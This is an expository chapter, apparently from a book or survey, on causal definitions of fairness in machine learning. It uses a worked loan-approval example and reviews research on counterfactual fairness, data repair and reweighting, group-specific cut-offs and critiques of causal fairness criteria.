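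*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) argues for modelling the causes of a disparity, using admissions figures from the University of California, Berkeley, where men's admission rate was 14 percentage points higher than women's. It describes two simple models that both produce this gap. In each, 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science departments, and the rest to arts departments.

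| | Admission rule | Women admitted | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | Science admits 80% of applicants and arts 10%, whatever their sex | 45% | 59% |
| Second model | Every department admits 10% of women and 24% of men | 10% | 24% |

Every department treats men and women alike in the first model and differently in the second. The models' overall admission rates differ, but if every department in the second admitted 45% of women and 59% of men, the two models would match exactly on sex and outcome. Any measure that uses only group, label and prediction would then give the same result for both, as it does for Hardt and colleagues' two populations of borrowers.

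Someone who also knew which department each person applied to could tell them apart by comparing men and women within departments. But this comparison is appropriate only if the choice of department was itself fair. If the university had steered women away from science, comparing people within departments would hide the discrimination. Deciding what to hold constant therefore takes some knowledge of causes. Plečko and Bareinboim add that US law often requires people who allege discrimination to show a strong causal connection between a practice and a disparity.

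### A causal graph for the loan table

A causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another if the first may directly affect the second. One possible graph for the loan table has these links:

- group → mark (officers may treat the groups differently)
- group → income → mark (group may affect income, which officers consider)
- age → mark (officers may prefer older applicants, and Group B happens to be younger)

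Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than including one, because it rules out an effect, while an arrow allows for an effect that may turn out to be zero. This graph has no arrow from age to income, for example, which amounts to assuming that age does not affect income.

A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable and a probability distribution for background variables, which stand for everything outside the graph, such as luck or an officer's mood. The following model would produce the loan table. In Group A, 60% of people have a high income and 70% are over 40, compared with 30% and 40% in Group B. Everyone starts with a 10% chance of a good mark, and the chance rises by 12 percentage points for being in Group A, 40 for a high income and 20 for being over 40. The average chance is then 60% in Group A and 30% in Group B.

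To work out what would have happened if someone had belonged to the other group, a researcher switches that person's group in the model, keeps the other equations and the background variables the same, and recalculates everything that depends on group.

### Splitting the gap into three parts

Drawing every arrow in a causal diagram is hard when a dataset has many variables. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore propose a template, the standard fairness model, which sorts the variables into four kinds: group, outcome, mediators (which group may affect, such as income) and confounders (which are correlated with group but not caused by it, such as age). The researcher doesn't need to know how variables of the same kind affect one another, but has to assume that no unrecorded factor links the four kinds.

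With this template, the gap in the loan table splits into three parts. Each row below changes one more thing about Group B.

| | Share with good marks | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Group B as recorded | 30% | |
| If officers treated them as members of Group A | 42% | 12 points (direct effect) |
| If they also had the incomes they would have had in Group A | 54% | 12 points (indirect effect) |
| Group A as recorded | 60% | 6 points (spurious effect) |

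The last 6 points come from age. Statisticians call this part spurious because group does not cause it. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) gives general formulas for the three effects. With Y for the mark, W for income and E for an average, and with the signs arranged so that the effects add up, they are:

direct = E[Y(A, W(B)) | B] − E[Y(B) | B]

indirect = E[Y(A) | B] − E[Y(A, W(B)) | B]

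spurious = E[Y(A) | A] − E[Y(A) | B]

Here Y(A, W(B)) is the mark a person would get if officers treated them as a member of Group A but their income stayed what it would be in Group B. The letter after each vertical bar is the person's actual group. Adding the three lines cancels the middle terms and leaves only the recorded gap. Nobody can observe those middle terms, so their values depend on the causal model.

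The split matters because people may object to one part and accept another. Plečko and Bareinboim connect the direct effect with the legal concept of disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of their group. They connect the indirect and spurious effects with disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral hurts one group more and the decision-maker may defend it as necessary to the business. A lender could argue that it needs to consider income, but it would struggle to defend the 12 points that come from officers treating applicants differently because of their group.

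Plečko and Bareinboim also prove that closing the overall gap during training almost never reduces all three effects to zero. In the loan example, the lender could reach demographic parity by giving Group B an 18-point advantage, which would cancel the 12 points from income and the 6 from age. The parity figure alone would not show this advantage, which some people would welcome as compensation and others would call a new form of discrimination.

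Averages can also hide effects on individuals, since a rule that strongly favours half of a group and strongly disfavours the other half may have no average effect. Measuring effects on smaller sets of people avoids this, but *Fair Enough?* (2023) points out that finer measures are more likely to need further assumptions before the data can determine them.

### The same decision in either group

The best-known causal definition of fairness applies to individuals. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, require that a person's prediction be the same as it would have been if they had belonged to another group, with everything not caused by group held fixed. If G is group, X the recorded features and Ŷ(g′) the prediction the person would have received in group g′, the condition is:

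P(Ŷ(g) = y | X = x, G = g) = P(Ŷ(g′) = y | X = x, G = g)

Both sides concern a person who really is in group g and has features x. The definition does not compare two people from different groups who have the same features.

Suppose that discrimination in the job market lowers everyone's income in Group B by $10,000. If X is recorded income in thousands of dollars and U is what the person would earn without that disadvantage, then X = U in Group A and X = U − 10 in Group B. A Group B applicant has an income of 35. Kusner and colleagues use a standard three-step calculation to find what would have happened in Group A:

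1. Work out the background variable from the recorded facts. Here U = 35 + 10 = 45.
2. Change the applicant's group to A in the equations.
3. Recalculate everything that group affects. The applicant's income becomes 45.

A lender that requires a recorded income of at least 40 rejects this applicant but would have approved the same person in Group A, so its rule is not counterfactually fair. If the lender applies the cut-off to U instead, it approves the applicant, because U is 45 in either group.

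The lender needs to know the applicant's group to calculate U, whereas Kamiran and Calders wanted a finished rule that didn't use it. Kusner and colleagues use car insurance to show why the group is needed. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, and people of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. A linear model that uses only the colour of the car overcharges people of that race. Adding race as a feature fixes the problem, because the model learns to subtract the effect of race on the choice of colour.

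Adding group as an input does not work when group also affects the outcome. If repayment depends on people's actual income, a program that receives income and group will learn to predict repayment from that income. The lender therefore has to first calculate U, the part of income that group does not affect, and train the program on U alone.

Counterfactual fairness is also most demanding for a lender in this case, because the applicant might have earned 45 in a fairer world but has only 35 with which to repay the loan. Kusner and colleagues accept this consequence. They argue that even a perfectly accurate record of defaults is not a fair basis for lending if group membership affects defaults, for instance because prejudiced employers turn people away. They concede that this may sound unfair to banks, but suggest, without testing it, that fairer lending could help disadvantaged borrowers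 succeed and eventually weaken the prejudice.

They describe three ways to build such a predictor, each with stronger assumptions than the one before.

| Level | What the predictor uses | What the developer must assume |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only recorded features that group does not affect | Which features group affects |
| 2 | An estimate of a hidden trait, such as knowledge | How the trait and group together produce the features, allowing for chance |
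| 3 | What remains of each feature after subtracting the effect of group | An exact equation for each feature |

The income example is at Level 3. Kusner and colleagues tested the levels on records of 21,790 US law students, using entrance-exam scores and earlier grades to predict first-year grades. Level 1 was impossible because they believed race and sex affected every feature. The typical error (root mean squared error) was 0.873 with all the features, 0.894 without race and sex, 0.929 at Level 2 and 0.918 at Level 3. The two causal models' errors were about 5–6% higher than the full model's, but Kusner and colleagues think the first-year grades are biased too, so some of that increase may not be a real loss of accuracy. When they simulated a change of race, the predictions of the two non-causal models changed. But the simulation assumed that the Level 2 model was true, so it could not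 test whether that model describes real students.

Researchers disagree about how much the causal model adds. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that any counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. In their tests on several data sets, two simple methods that kept people in the same order within their group were fairer, more accurate and faster than three causal algorithms. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the equivalence. Kusner and colleagues had proved the narrower result that parity follows if the developer can calculate the background variables exactly from a person's group and features. If the developer can only estimate them, the groups' average predictions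 may differ.

The income example supports Rosenblatt and Witter's practical point. If U has the same distribution in both groups, a lender that approves the top half of each group by recorded income approves exactly the same people as one that calculates U and approves the top half overall. The first lender needs no causal model. The case for a causal model is stronger when group affects an outcome in several ways and only some of them are unfair, because demographic parity can't distinguish the fair ways from the unfair ones.

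### Allowing some effects and removing others

Path-specific fairness makes that distinction by requiring that group not affect the decision along causal paths that people judge unfair, while allowing effects along the others. Suppose that $6,000 of Group B's $10,000 income gap comes from working shorter hours, which the lender considers an acceptable reason for a difference, and $4,000 comes from lower pay for the same work. The lender then changes group only along the pay path, which raises the applicant's income from $35,000 to an adjusted $39,000.

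| What the lender uses | Income (thousands) | Decision with a cut-off of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded income | 35 | Reject |
| Income with the pay path corrected | 39 | Reject |
| Income with both paths corrected | 45 | Approve |

The decision on the applicant now depends on whether shorter hours are a free choice. If Group B works fewer hours because employers won't offer its members full-time jobs, the path through hours is unfair too, and the right figure is 45.

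People can agree on the graph and still disagree about whether a path in it is fair. Kusner and colleagues, discussing the Berkeley figures, treat women's choice of more competitive courses as their own, whatever cultural background led to it. Plečko and Bareinboim attribute the different choices in their model to social pressures. Someone who takes the second view may not accept the path through department as fair.

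Real causal graphs often have overlapping paths. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, give an example in which race affects educational opportunities, which affect both an applicant's preparation for college and their score on an admissions test. Preparation also affects the score. An admissions committee might accept the effect of race that passes through preparation but not the effect of better access to test coaching.

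To check for the unfair effect, a researcher changes the applicant's race and recalculates their opportunities, but holds their preparation fixed. The researcher then recalculates the test score from the new opportunities and the old preparation, and makes the decision using the new score and the applicant's actual race. The policy passes if the expected share of applicants admitted does not change. A college with an affirmative-action policy could let race affect its decisions directly while still removing this effect on test scores.

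Nilforoshan and colleagues explain these definitions but oppose using them to design policies, because they prove that a different policy would nearly always serve the decision-makers' own goals better. Critics also question whether anyone can know the right causal graph and whether race can be a cause.

### Repairing the data before training

One way to apply these ideas is to change the data, after which a developer can train any model in the usual way. Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2025), in *CausalPre*, offer a method that does not need a full causal graph. The user instead sorts the features. Some are sensitive, such as race. Some are inadmissible, meaning that they carry information about group and should not affect the decision. Others are admissible, so they may affect the decision even if group affects them, and the rest have no bearing on group. The method aims for data in which the label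 depends on group only through permitted features:

P(repaired data) = P(all features) × P(label | permitted features)

It works in four steps:

1. Measure how strongly each pair of columns is related.
2. Put closely related columns together in small, overlapping sets, because a table of every possible combination of features would be far too large.
3. Make one more set from the label and the permitted features most closely related to it.
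4. Build a new file one set at a time, drawing values at random in the proportions found in the old file.

In the loan example, suppose the lender permits income but not group or age. The equations given earlier produce these good marks:

| | High income | Low income |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 274 of 360 (76%) | 86 of 240 (36%) |
| Group B | 70 of 120 (58%) | 50 of 280 (18%) |
| Both | 344 of 480 (72%) | 136 of 520 (26%) |

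The new file would apply the rates in the bottom row to everybody. Good risks would then make up 53.5% of Group A and 39.8% of Group B, so the gap would fall from 30 points to 13.7. Income accounts for only 12 of those 13.7 points. The other 1.7 remain because high earners are more often in Group A, so some of the officers' favouritism and some of the effect of age appear in the combined rates as effects of income. A permitted feature can therefore bring back part of an effect that the user meant to remove.

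Zheng and colleagues evaluated CausalPre on Adult, COMPAS and Census-KDD, a set of 196,130 US census records. They trained three kinds of model on repaired data and tested them on unaltered data, measuring discrimination by comparing the groups' odds of a positive prediction among people with the same admissible features. On Census-KDD, discrimination fell by 77% with logistic regression, 69% with a random forest (a collection of decision trees) and 59% with a neural network. The models' ability to rank positive cases above negative ones fell by less than 0.7%.

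On Adult, the models ranked cases 1.67% better on average with CausalPre than with Cap-MF, an earlier causal repair method, and were about as fair or fairer. On the much smaller COMPAS data set, another method, OTClean, did about as well as CausalPre, but it ran out of memory on the two larger data sets. CausalPre repaired the largest in under two minutes.

These scores measure agreement with the recorded labels, so they don't show whether the repaired data are closer to the truth. It is also unclear why CausalPre should do better than deleting the sensitive and inadmissible columns, because in principle a flexible program trained on the permitted features alone would learn the same probabilities. A more definite advantage is that the repaired file keeps the columns that deletion would remove, which people may need for other tasks.

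CausalPre leaves unequal incomes as they are. In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) try to reconstruct the data of a "fictitious and normatively desired" world in which group membership has no effect on the outcome, directly or indirectly. They compare two existing methods, *fairadapt* and residual-based warping. Both start from a causal graph and change every variable that group membership affects, including the label. A person keeps their rank within their own group but receives the value that someone of that rank has in the other group. In the income example, this changes the Group B applicant's income from 35 to 45.

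Leininger and colleagues first simulated loan applicants in both an unfair and a fair world, so they could check the repaired results against the fair ones. Over 25 simulations, the average gap in positive predictions was 17.5 points in the unfair world, 1.3 in the fair world and 1.8 after either repair. They then used 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022, in which lenders had approved 67.9% of white applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants.

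| Mortgage data | Original | *fairadapt* | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in positive predictions | 19.1 points | 1.1 points | 0.6 points |
| Gap in false positive rates | 16.0 points | 0.9 points | 1.2 points |
| Gap in false negative rates | 17.7 points | 1.1 points | 1.0 points |
| Ranking performance (1 is perfect) | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.713 |

All the gaps nearly vanish at once. This is normally impossible when base rates differ, but the repair makes them nearly equal. Leininger and colleagues altered the test data as well as the training data, so the mortgage results mainly confirm that the repair worked as designed. They can't show that the repaired records resemble those a fair Wisconsin would have produced.

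The method also assumes that the whole difference between the groups is unjust. Leininger and colleagues say this is reasonable if the difference comes entirely from past discrimination and biased data collection, and add that a version of their approach can allow causal paths considered acceptable. Their mortgage graph includes the loan's size and purpose and the applicant's debt ratio, age and gender, but not credit scores. Bhutta and colleagues found that credit scores and other recorded risk factors explained most of the national gap in denials. A lender that used the repaired data would be choosing to disregard such differences in risk. Someone may favour that choice on moral grounds, but it doesn't follow from the data alone.

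### Choosing weights with a causal graph

Reweighting and causal debiasing can overlap. *Causal Fairness-Guided Dataset Reweighting using Neural Networks* (Zhao, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) uses a causal graph to set each record's weight. Unlike Reweighing, the method can give different weights to people with the same group and label.

The method uses two connected neural networks. The first copies the structure of the causal graph and learns to predict each variable from its direct causes. The second uses the same equations, but the researcher sets everyone's group to one value and then to the other. A discriminator then predicts from each predicted outcome which value the researcher set. People whose predicted outcomes reveal little about that value get more weight, and people whose predicted outcomes change a lot with group get less. A limit on how far the weights can vary stops the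 method from ignoring too many records. To remove only some effects, the researcher applies the changed group value along the unfair paths and keeps the original value along the others.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute. They compared it with two programs that generate new data (FairGAN and CFGAN) and with CISD, a weighting method that does not use a causal graph.

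| Adult data | Total effect of sex on the label | Accuracy of logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.5 points | 81.7% |
| Causal weights | 0.2 points | 81.6% |
| FairGAN | 0.2 points | 80.4% |
| CFGAN | 1.1 points | 80.1% |
| CISD | 2.1 points | 81.2% |

The accuracy figures varied by one to two points, so the differences in accuracy between methods mean little. The reduction in the effect of sex is much clearer. On COMPAS, the weights cut the effect of race from 23.9 points to 0.4 and left accuracy almost unchanged at 65%.

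For one set of people in the Adult dataset, changing sex altered the chance of a high income by 12.5 percentage points. Causal weights reduced this difference to 0.2 points. A Level 1 predictor, built for counterfactual fairness, achieved the same reduction but lowered the accuracy of logistic regression to 76.4%. A Level 3 predictor kept its accuracy but left a difference of 11.2 points. Zhao and colleagues think the Level 3 predictor's exact equations were probably wrong for these data.

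The weights raise some concern because, in the Adult dataset, older people from Europe or Asia tended to get the highest ones and younger Black people from Caribbean countries the lowest. Correcting for sex therefore made the model learn less from a group that may already face discrimination, and Zhao and colleagues do not report whether predictions for that group got worse. The method also requires a graph. They took theirs from earlier research and acknowledge that people who work with real data often don't have an adequate one.

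### Learning fair predictions from invented data

Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *FairPFN*, try to do without a user's graph altogether. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on data from about 1.5 million invented causal mechanisms. Because they had created the mechanisms, they could calculate what the outcomes would have been if group had no effect. Each round of training went as follows:

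1. Create a random causal model in which group has two values and nothing else in the model affects it.
2. Use the model to generate features and labels that contain the effects of group.
3. Cut every arrow that leaves group and generate the labels again. These are the fair labels.
4. Show the transformer some of the biased records and ask it to predict the fair labels for others.
5. Adjust the transformer to reduce its errors.

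Training FairPFN took about three days on one graphics card. To use it, a lender supplies its own records and specifies which column is the protected attribute. FairPFN then predicts fair outcomes without further training.

Robertson and colleagues tested the system on 600 new synthetic data sets with known true effects. The comparison included an ordinary model, Kusner and colleagues' three levels and a method that enforces group fairness during training. On 40% of the data sets, no other method was both fairer and more accurate. That is a good result for a system without a causal graph, since some of the other methods had the true causal information. The remaining effect of group membership was usually within 20 percentage points of zero, which is a wide margin, and the largest errors came mainly from data sets with fewer than 250 records.

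The researchers also used the law-school records and the Adult dataset. In both, the average effect of the protected attribute on predictions was below one percentage point, and accuracy was close to the ordinary model's. For individuals, changing the attribute moved the prediction by less than 5 points in the law-school data and less than 20 in Adult. Nobody knows the true effects in real data, so the researchers calculated these figures using causal graphs they assumed were correct.

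FairPFN handles only one protected attribute, which must have exactly two values, and it removes all of that attribute's effects, including any that people might consider acceptable. When Robertson and colleagues corrected the law-school predictions for race, the predictions became more closely related to sex than the ordinary model's. If something else in the data affects group membership, FairPFN behaves like an ordinary classifier.

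FairPFN also still relies on causal assumptions, which are now made in choosing the invented mechanisms that generate its training data. Two mechanisms can produce the same records but imply different fair outcomes, as the Berkeley models did for sex and admission. When this happens, FairPFN in effect averages over the possible explanations, giving more weight to those that were common in its training data, whether or not they are common in lending.

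## The case for better data or different decision rules

Reweighting and causal debiasing both try to get a fairer model out of the records a lender already has. Some researchers think lenders should instead collect the data their records lack. When an accurate model still leads to unfair decisions, these researchers would keep the model and change how the lender turns its predictions into decisions.

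### Finding out what the data lack

When a model has a higher error rate for one group than another, developers often adjust it until the rates match. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, object that this can reduce accuracy, which is hard to justify in medicine or criminal justice. They would first find out why the rates differ.

In this method, one imagines training the same program many times on different samples of the same size. The typical prediction for any kind of applicant is the one most of the resulting models make. The best possible prediction is the one a perfect rule would make from the same features. A group's error rate then has three parts.

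| Part | Where the errors come from | What can reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | The typical prediction differs from the best possible one | A more suitable kind of model |
| Variance | Individual models differ from the typical prediction | More people in the training data |
| Noise | Even the best possible prediction is sometimes wrong | More informative features |

("Bias" has a narrow statistical meaning here and has nothing to do with prejudice.) The gap between groups is the sum of the differences:

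gap = |(noise A − noise B) + (bias A − bias B) + (variance A − variance B)|

For yes-or-no predictions, variance counts as negative wherever the typical prediction is wrong, because a model that departs from it is then right.

Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between the groups, no model can have equal expected error rates without more information or added bias or variance. Forcing the rates to match without more information would make some predictions worse than they need to be.

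To find out whether more people would help, a developer can train on larger and larger samples and fit a curve to each group's error rate:

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of records and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited records. Suppose that for Group B α is 2, β is 0.5 and δ is 20%. The error rate is then 30% with 400 records and 25% with 1,600, but it never falls below 20%. If δ for Group A is 12%, a gap of 8 points will remain however many applicants the lender adds. To reduce that gap, the lender should try other kinds of model or look for new features, such as a record of rent payments. Comparing two kinds of model on the same features helps the lender choose between these options, because the noise is the same for both models.

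Chen and colleagues tried this on the Adult dataset with a random forest that did not use sex as a feature. The model missed 44.8% of high-income women and 38.8% of high-income men. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 records reduced the gap in missed cases by 40%. But they estimated from fitted curves that even unlimited records would leave a gap of about 4 points, and that the gap in false positives would stay at about 8 points.

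The researchers then looked for where the gap between men and women was widest. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. In other occupations, the figures were 54.3% and 46.1%. They suggest that the features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that dividing managerial jobs into finer categories could help. They did not collect those categories, so this remains a plausible guess.

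A group's size can be a poor guide to what further data to collect about it. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients, white patients made up 71% of the data but did not have the lowest error rate. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, so a hospital could check what information it is missing about those patients.

Chen and colleagues don't analyze prejudiced labels. More records don't correct such labels, as we saw with the hiring ratings, so the lender would need a better label, just as Obermeyer and colleagues used a measure of illness instead of health spending.

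### A different cut-off for each group

A lender that can't get better data can still change its decisions. Suppose a model sorts the applicants in the loan table into three bands and gives each band a score equal to the share of its people with good marks.

| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 300 people, 240 good risks | 50 people, 40 good risks |
| 40% | 300 people, 120 good risks | 100 people, 40 good risks |
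| 16% | Nobody | 250 people, 40 good risks |

With a 50% cut-off for everyone, the lender approves the top band, which contains 67% of Group A's good risks and 33% of Group B's. If it lowers the cut-off for Group B to 40%, it approves 67% of the good risks in each group, which satisfies equal opportunity. Accuracy on the recorded labels falls from 73% to 71%, because 60 of the 100 newly approved people have bad marks. The new rule also approves 25% of the bad risks in each group, so it satisfies equalized odds as well, but only because of the particular numbers in this example.

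Researchers call this kind of correction post-processing because it happens after training. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* summarises proofs that the best rule satisfying demographic parity, equal true positive rates or equal false positive rates always uses group-specific cut-offs. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) reaches the same conclusion for a lender that must satisfy demographic parity.

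Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, extend the result to many more fairness measures and to lenders that want to reduce a gap without closing it. They prove that the best available trade-offs come from cut-offs on each person's true chance of success, whether the developer alters the data, the training or the decisions. The argument can also help a court that asks whether a decision-maker could have met its goals with less inequality, because the best possible trade-offs indicate how much less was achievable.

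Their proof also implies that, under some fairness measures, the best rule can set an upper limit on predicted success and turn away the people most likely to succeed. For example, if a measure requires approved borrowers in both groups to repay at the same rate, a lender whose Group A borrowers repay more reliably could comply by rejecting the safest of them. Critics call this cherry-picking, and it is a good reason to check what a measure rewards before optimising for it.

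### Cruz and Hardt's comparison

These proofs assume accurate scores, which real models only approximate. In 2016, Hardt and colleagues proposed using group-specific cut-offs to achieve equalized odds, and hundreds of later papers claimed to improve on them. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested those claims by training 11,000 models on six data sets of between 49,000 and 2.3 million records each.

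They suspected that earlier comparisons had been unfair to cut-offs in two ways. Some new methods started from a more accurate model. Many also left part of the gap in place, while researchers usually set the cut-offs to remove all of it, which costs more accuracy. Cruz and Hardt's main experiment dealt with both problems as follows:

1. On each of five US census data sets, train 1,000 models, 50 for each of 20 methods. The methods were four ordinary kinds of model and 16 combinations of such models with five fairness methods.
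2. "Unprocess" every model by choosing the cut-offs that make it most accurate, with no regard for fairness.
3. Pick the single most accurate model that results.
4. Choose new cut-offs for this model at every permitted size of gap, and compare the results with all 1,000 original models.

On every data set, the one model with adjusted cut-offs matched or beat all the others at every size of gap, allowing for statistical uncertainty. Adjusting the cut-offs also took much less computation than the competing methods, one of which took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

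On three of the five data sets, however, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computation these methods use may have improved the scores. Their comparison covered only equalized odds and tabular data, and included neither Reweighing nor any causal method. The labels were survey answers about matters such as income and employment, so the results don't show how cut-offs perform when the labels are prejudiced.

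Two other papers make it less likely that Cruz and Hardt's result was peculiar to their data, although neither repeats their test. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compares fairness methods on artificial records, which a program generates from real ones with added randomness to protect privacy. Post-processing gave the best trade-offs and was more reliable than changing the data or the training, although one of the three post-processing methods gave erratic results. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) tests whether a developer gains by changing the training first and the decisions afterwards. The combination usually performed somewhere between the two methods used alone.

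### Why causal rules can leave everyone worse off

Nilforoshan and colleagues use group-specific cut-offs to argue against causal definitions of fairness. Their example is a college with a limited number of places. The people with a say in admissions want more graduates and may also want more students from a disadvantaged group. The value of admitting an applicant is then:

value = chance of graduating if admitted + λ if the applicant is from the disadvantaged group

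λ is zero for someone who cares only about graduation and larger for someone who cares more about diversity. More generally, the argument covers any set of people who meet two conditions. They must agree on which applicants would be worth admitting if places were unlimited, and they must rank the applicants within each group in the same order. They may disagree about how to compare applicants from different groups.

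If the college rejects one applicant and admits a weaker one from the same group, the people judging its policy would all prefer to swap the two. Every policy that can't be improved in this way consists of a cut-off for each group. A causal definition of fairness adds a requirement that these cut-offs will usually fail to meet.

Counterfactual equalized odds, for instance, requires equal admission rates for the two groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not. The first requirement ties one group's cut-off to the other's, and the number of places then determines both. The second requirement therefore holds only by coincidence, as it did in the loan example.

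Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that this happens for almost every possible population, meaning that exceptions exist but are infinitely rare. If a policy satisfies counterfactual equalized odds, path-specific fairness (which includes counterfactual fairness) or a related definition called conditional principal fairness, the college could adopt another policy that everyone covered by the argument would prefer. The proof assumes that applicants' values vary smoothly instead of falling into bands. Ordinary equalized odds is open to the same objection, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer it to the causal version.

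The researchers illustrated the theorem with 100,000 simulated applicants, using their causal graph of race, opportunities, preparation and test scores, with λ set to one quarter. Applicants from the disadvantaged group had lower test scores on average. For each causal definition they tried, another policy produced more graduates and admitted more students from the disadvantaged group. Under counterfactual fairness, the college's best policy was a lottery that gave every applicant the same chance, regardless of group or test score.

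Counterfactual fairness leads to the lottery through averaging. Suppose the applicant with the best chance of admission has an 80% chance. This must equal the average chance across all the test scores the applicant might have earned in the other group. None of those chances can exceed 80%, so they must all be exactly 80%. If every score was possible for that applicant, everyone in the other group has an 80% chance, and the same averaging gives everyone in the applicant's own group 80% too. The number of places determines the actual shared chance.

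The argument fails if group membership changes everyone's score by the same amount. This was true of the earlier income example, where a cut-off of $40,000 for Group A and $30,000 for Group B would be counterfactually fair. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform effects to be rare.

Nilforoshan and colleagues propose stating which outcomes people value and choosing the policy that best achieves them. In the loan example, a lender could add 25 points to every Group B score and keep a cut-off of 50%, which would approve the same people as the lower cut-off did. Choosing a policy by its outcomes still requires causal reasoning, because the college or lender must predict the effects of its decisions. Nilforoshan and colleagues accept that it is difficult to predict these effects and to get people to state their preferences. *Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) offers a compromise that keeps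 a formal measure of fairness. It rules out any policy that could be improved for one group without harming another, then picks the least unfair of the rest.

The theorem is a weaker argument against someone who cares how the college reaches a decision, and it does not cover someone who thinks it wrong for race to influence admission through biased tests, whatever the results. It also proves that a better policy exists but does not show how much better it is, and outside the lottery case the difference could be small.

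### Replies from causal researchers

In *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) propose benefit fairness, which requires that people who would gain equally from a decision have the same chance of receiving it, whatever their group. They prove that a policy that puts limited resources where they do the most good can always satisfy this requirement, so causal fairness need not be wasteful. But benefit fairness differs from the definitions that Nilforoshan and colleagues criticise, so the result does not defend those older definitions.

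Benefit fairness can still leave a large gap between groups' treatment rates, as in Plečko and Bareinboim's invented example of a hospital that can operate on half of its cancer patients. The sickest patients gain most from surgery, and the men are sicker because the women get regular screening and earlier diagnoses. Treating whoever would gain most means operating on 75% of the men and 25% of the women. If the hospital considers this unfair, it can use a causal model to estimate how much each woman would gain if her illness were as advanced as it would have been in a man, then apply one cut-off to everybody. Or it can use the actual benefits with separate cut-offs for men and women. For example, requiring a 21-point gain in survival for men and a 12-point gain for women leads to surgery for about 60% of the men and 40% of the women.

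Causal adjustment and separate cut-offs select exactly the same patients if the cut-offs produce the gap that the causal model implies and the adjustment keeps the ranking within each group unchanged. In that case, the causal model serves to justify how far apart the cut-offs should be, which the scores alone cannot do.

Ricardo Silva, one of Kusner's co-authors on the original definition, defends it in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. He was mainly answering other critics, but his argument that counterfactual fairness limits predictions and not decisions also applies here. A college can make fair predictions and then reserve places for particular groups. Nilforoshan and colleagues applied the definition directly to decisions, and Silva admits that his paper had blurred the distinction. But the distinction alone doesn't avoid the lottery problem.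 By the same averaging argument, a counterfactually fair prediction calculated only from race and test scores would be the same for everyone, and so of no use to the college.

Silva also considers who should bear the risk. If prejudice makes a business more likely to fail, a lender that predicts failure "as is" takes the prejudice as given. Lowering the cut-off for disadvantaged applicants by some "fudge factor" is contentious, and it leaves them with the debt if their businesses fail. He would prefer governments or charities to share the losses. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that fairer lending harms borrowers, but it needs money and institutions that a lender can't supply alone.

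Other causal research supports part of the critics' case. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) finds that fairness and accuracy almost always conflict on several real data sets. It measures how much accuracy a developer loses by removing the effect of group membership along each causal path, so that people can decide which removals are worth the lost accuracy.

### Objections to cut-offs and new data

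Any errors in the labels carry over to the cut-offs. In the loan table's prejudiced history, 240 people in Group B would repay, but only 120 of them have good marks. The lower cut-off approves 80 of those 120 and 70 people with bad marks. It therefore approves between 33% and 63% of the people in Group B who would repay, depending on which bad marks are wrong, compared with 67% in Group A. In the recorded figures, the rate would be 67% for both groups.

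Separate cut-offs also openly treat people differently by group. In the loan example, the lender rejects 300 people in Group A with a score of 40% and approves 100 people in Group B with the same score. Many people would object to this even if they accepted the goal. Wilms and Heitz reply that other methods can do the same thing less visibly, and give an example in which a method that changes the training produces different cut-offs for each group, even though it has no access to group membership. This weakens the objection as a reason to prefer other methods, but it won't satisfy someone who opposes different treatment in any form.

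When no pair of cut-offs gives both groups the same error rates, the lender can make the rates exactly equal only by deciding some cases at random. Chen and colleagues consider this unethical when doctors are judging how ill patients are. Cruz and Hardt give an example in which allowing a gap of 5 percentage points between the groups' error rates removes the need for randomness. Cut-offs can also go out of date if a group's base rate changes, and *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) recommends estimating the new rates before choosing new cut-offs.

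Better data would avoid several of these problems, but collecting it costs money. Chen and colleagues advise developers to estimate how useful a new feature would be before collecting it widely. Missing outcomes can be especially expensive to collect, because the lender would have to lend to some of the people it now rejects. If the lowest band's score of 16% is correct, 84 of every 100 loans made to confirm it would end in default.

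## Which method corrects which kind of bias

A lender that can't afford to collect new outcomes has to correct the records it already has. All the histories of the loan table produce the same records, but a correction that fixes the data under one history can make it worse under another.

### One weight in several histories

In three of the histories, 60% of Group B would repay, but only 30% have good marks. In the first, prejudiced officers marked down half of the good risks. In the second, a rival lender took 300 of them, and in the third, strict branches charged them late fees. In each case, giving Group B's records with good marks a weight of 3.5 brings the group's share of good marks back to 60%. Reweighing, which makes group and label independent, brings both groups' shares to 48% whatever the history.

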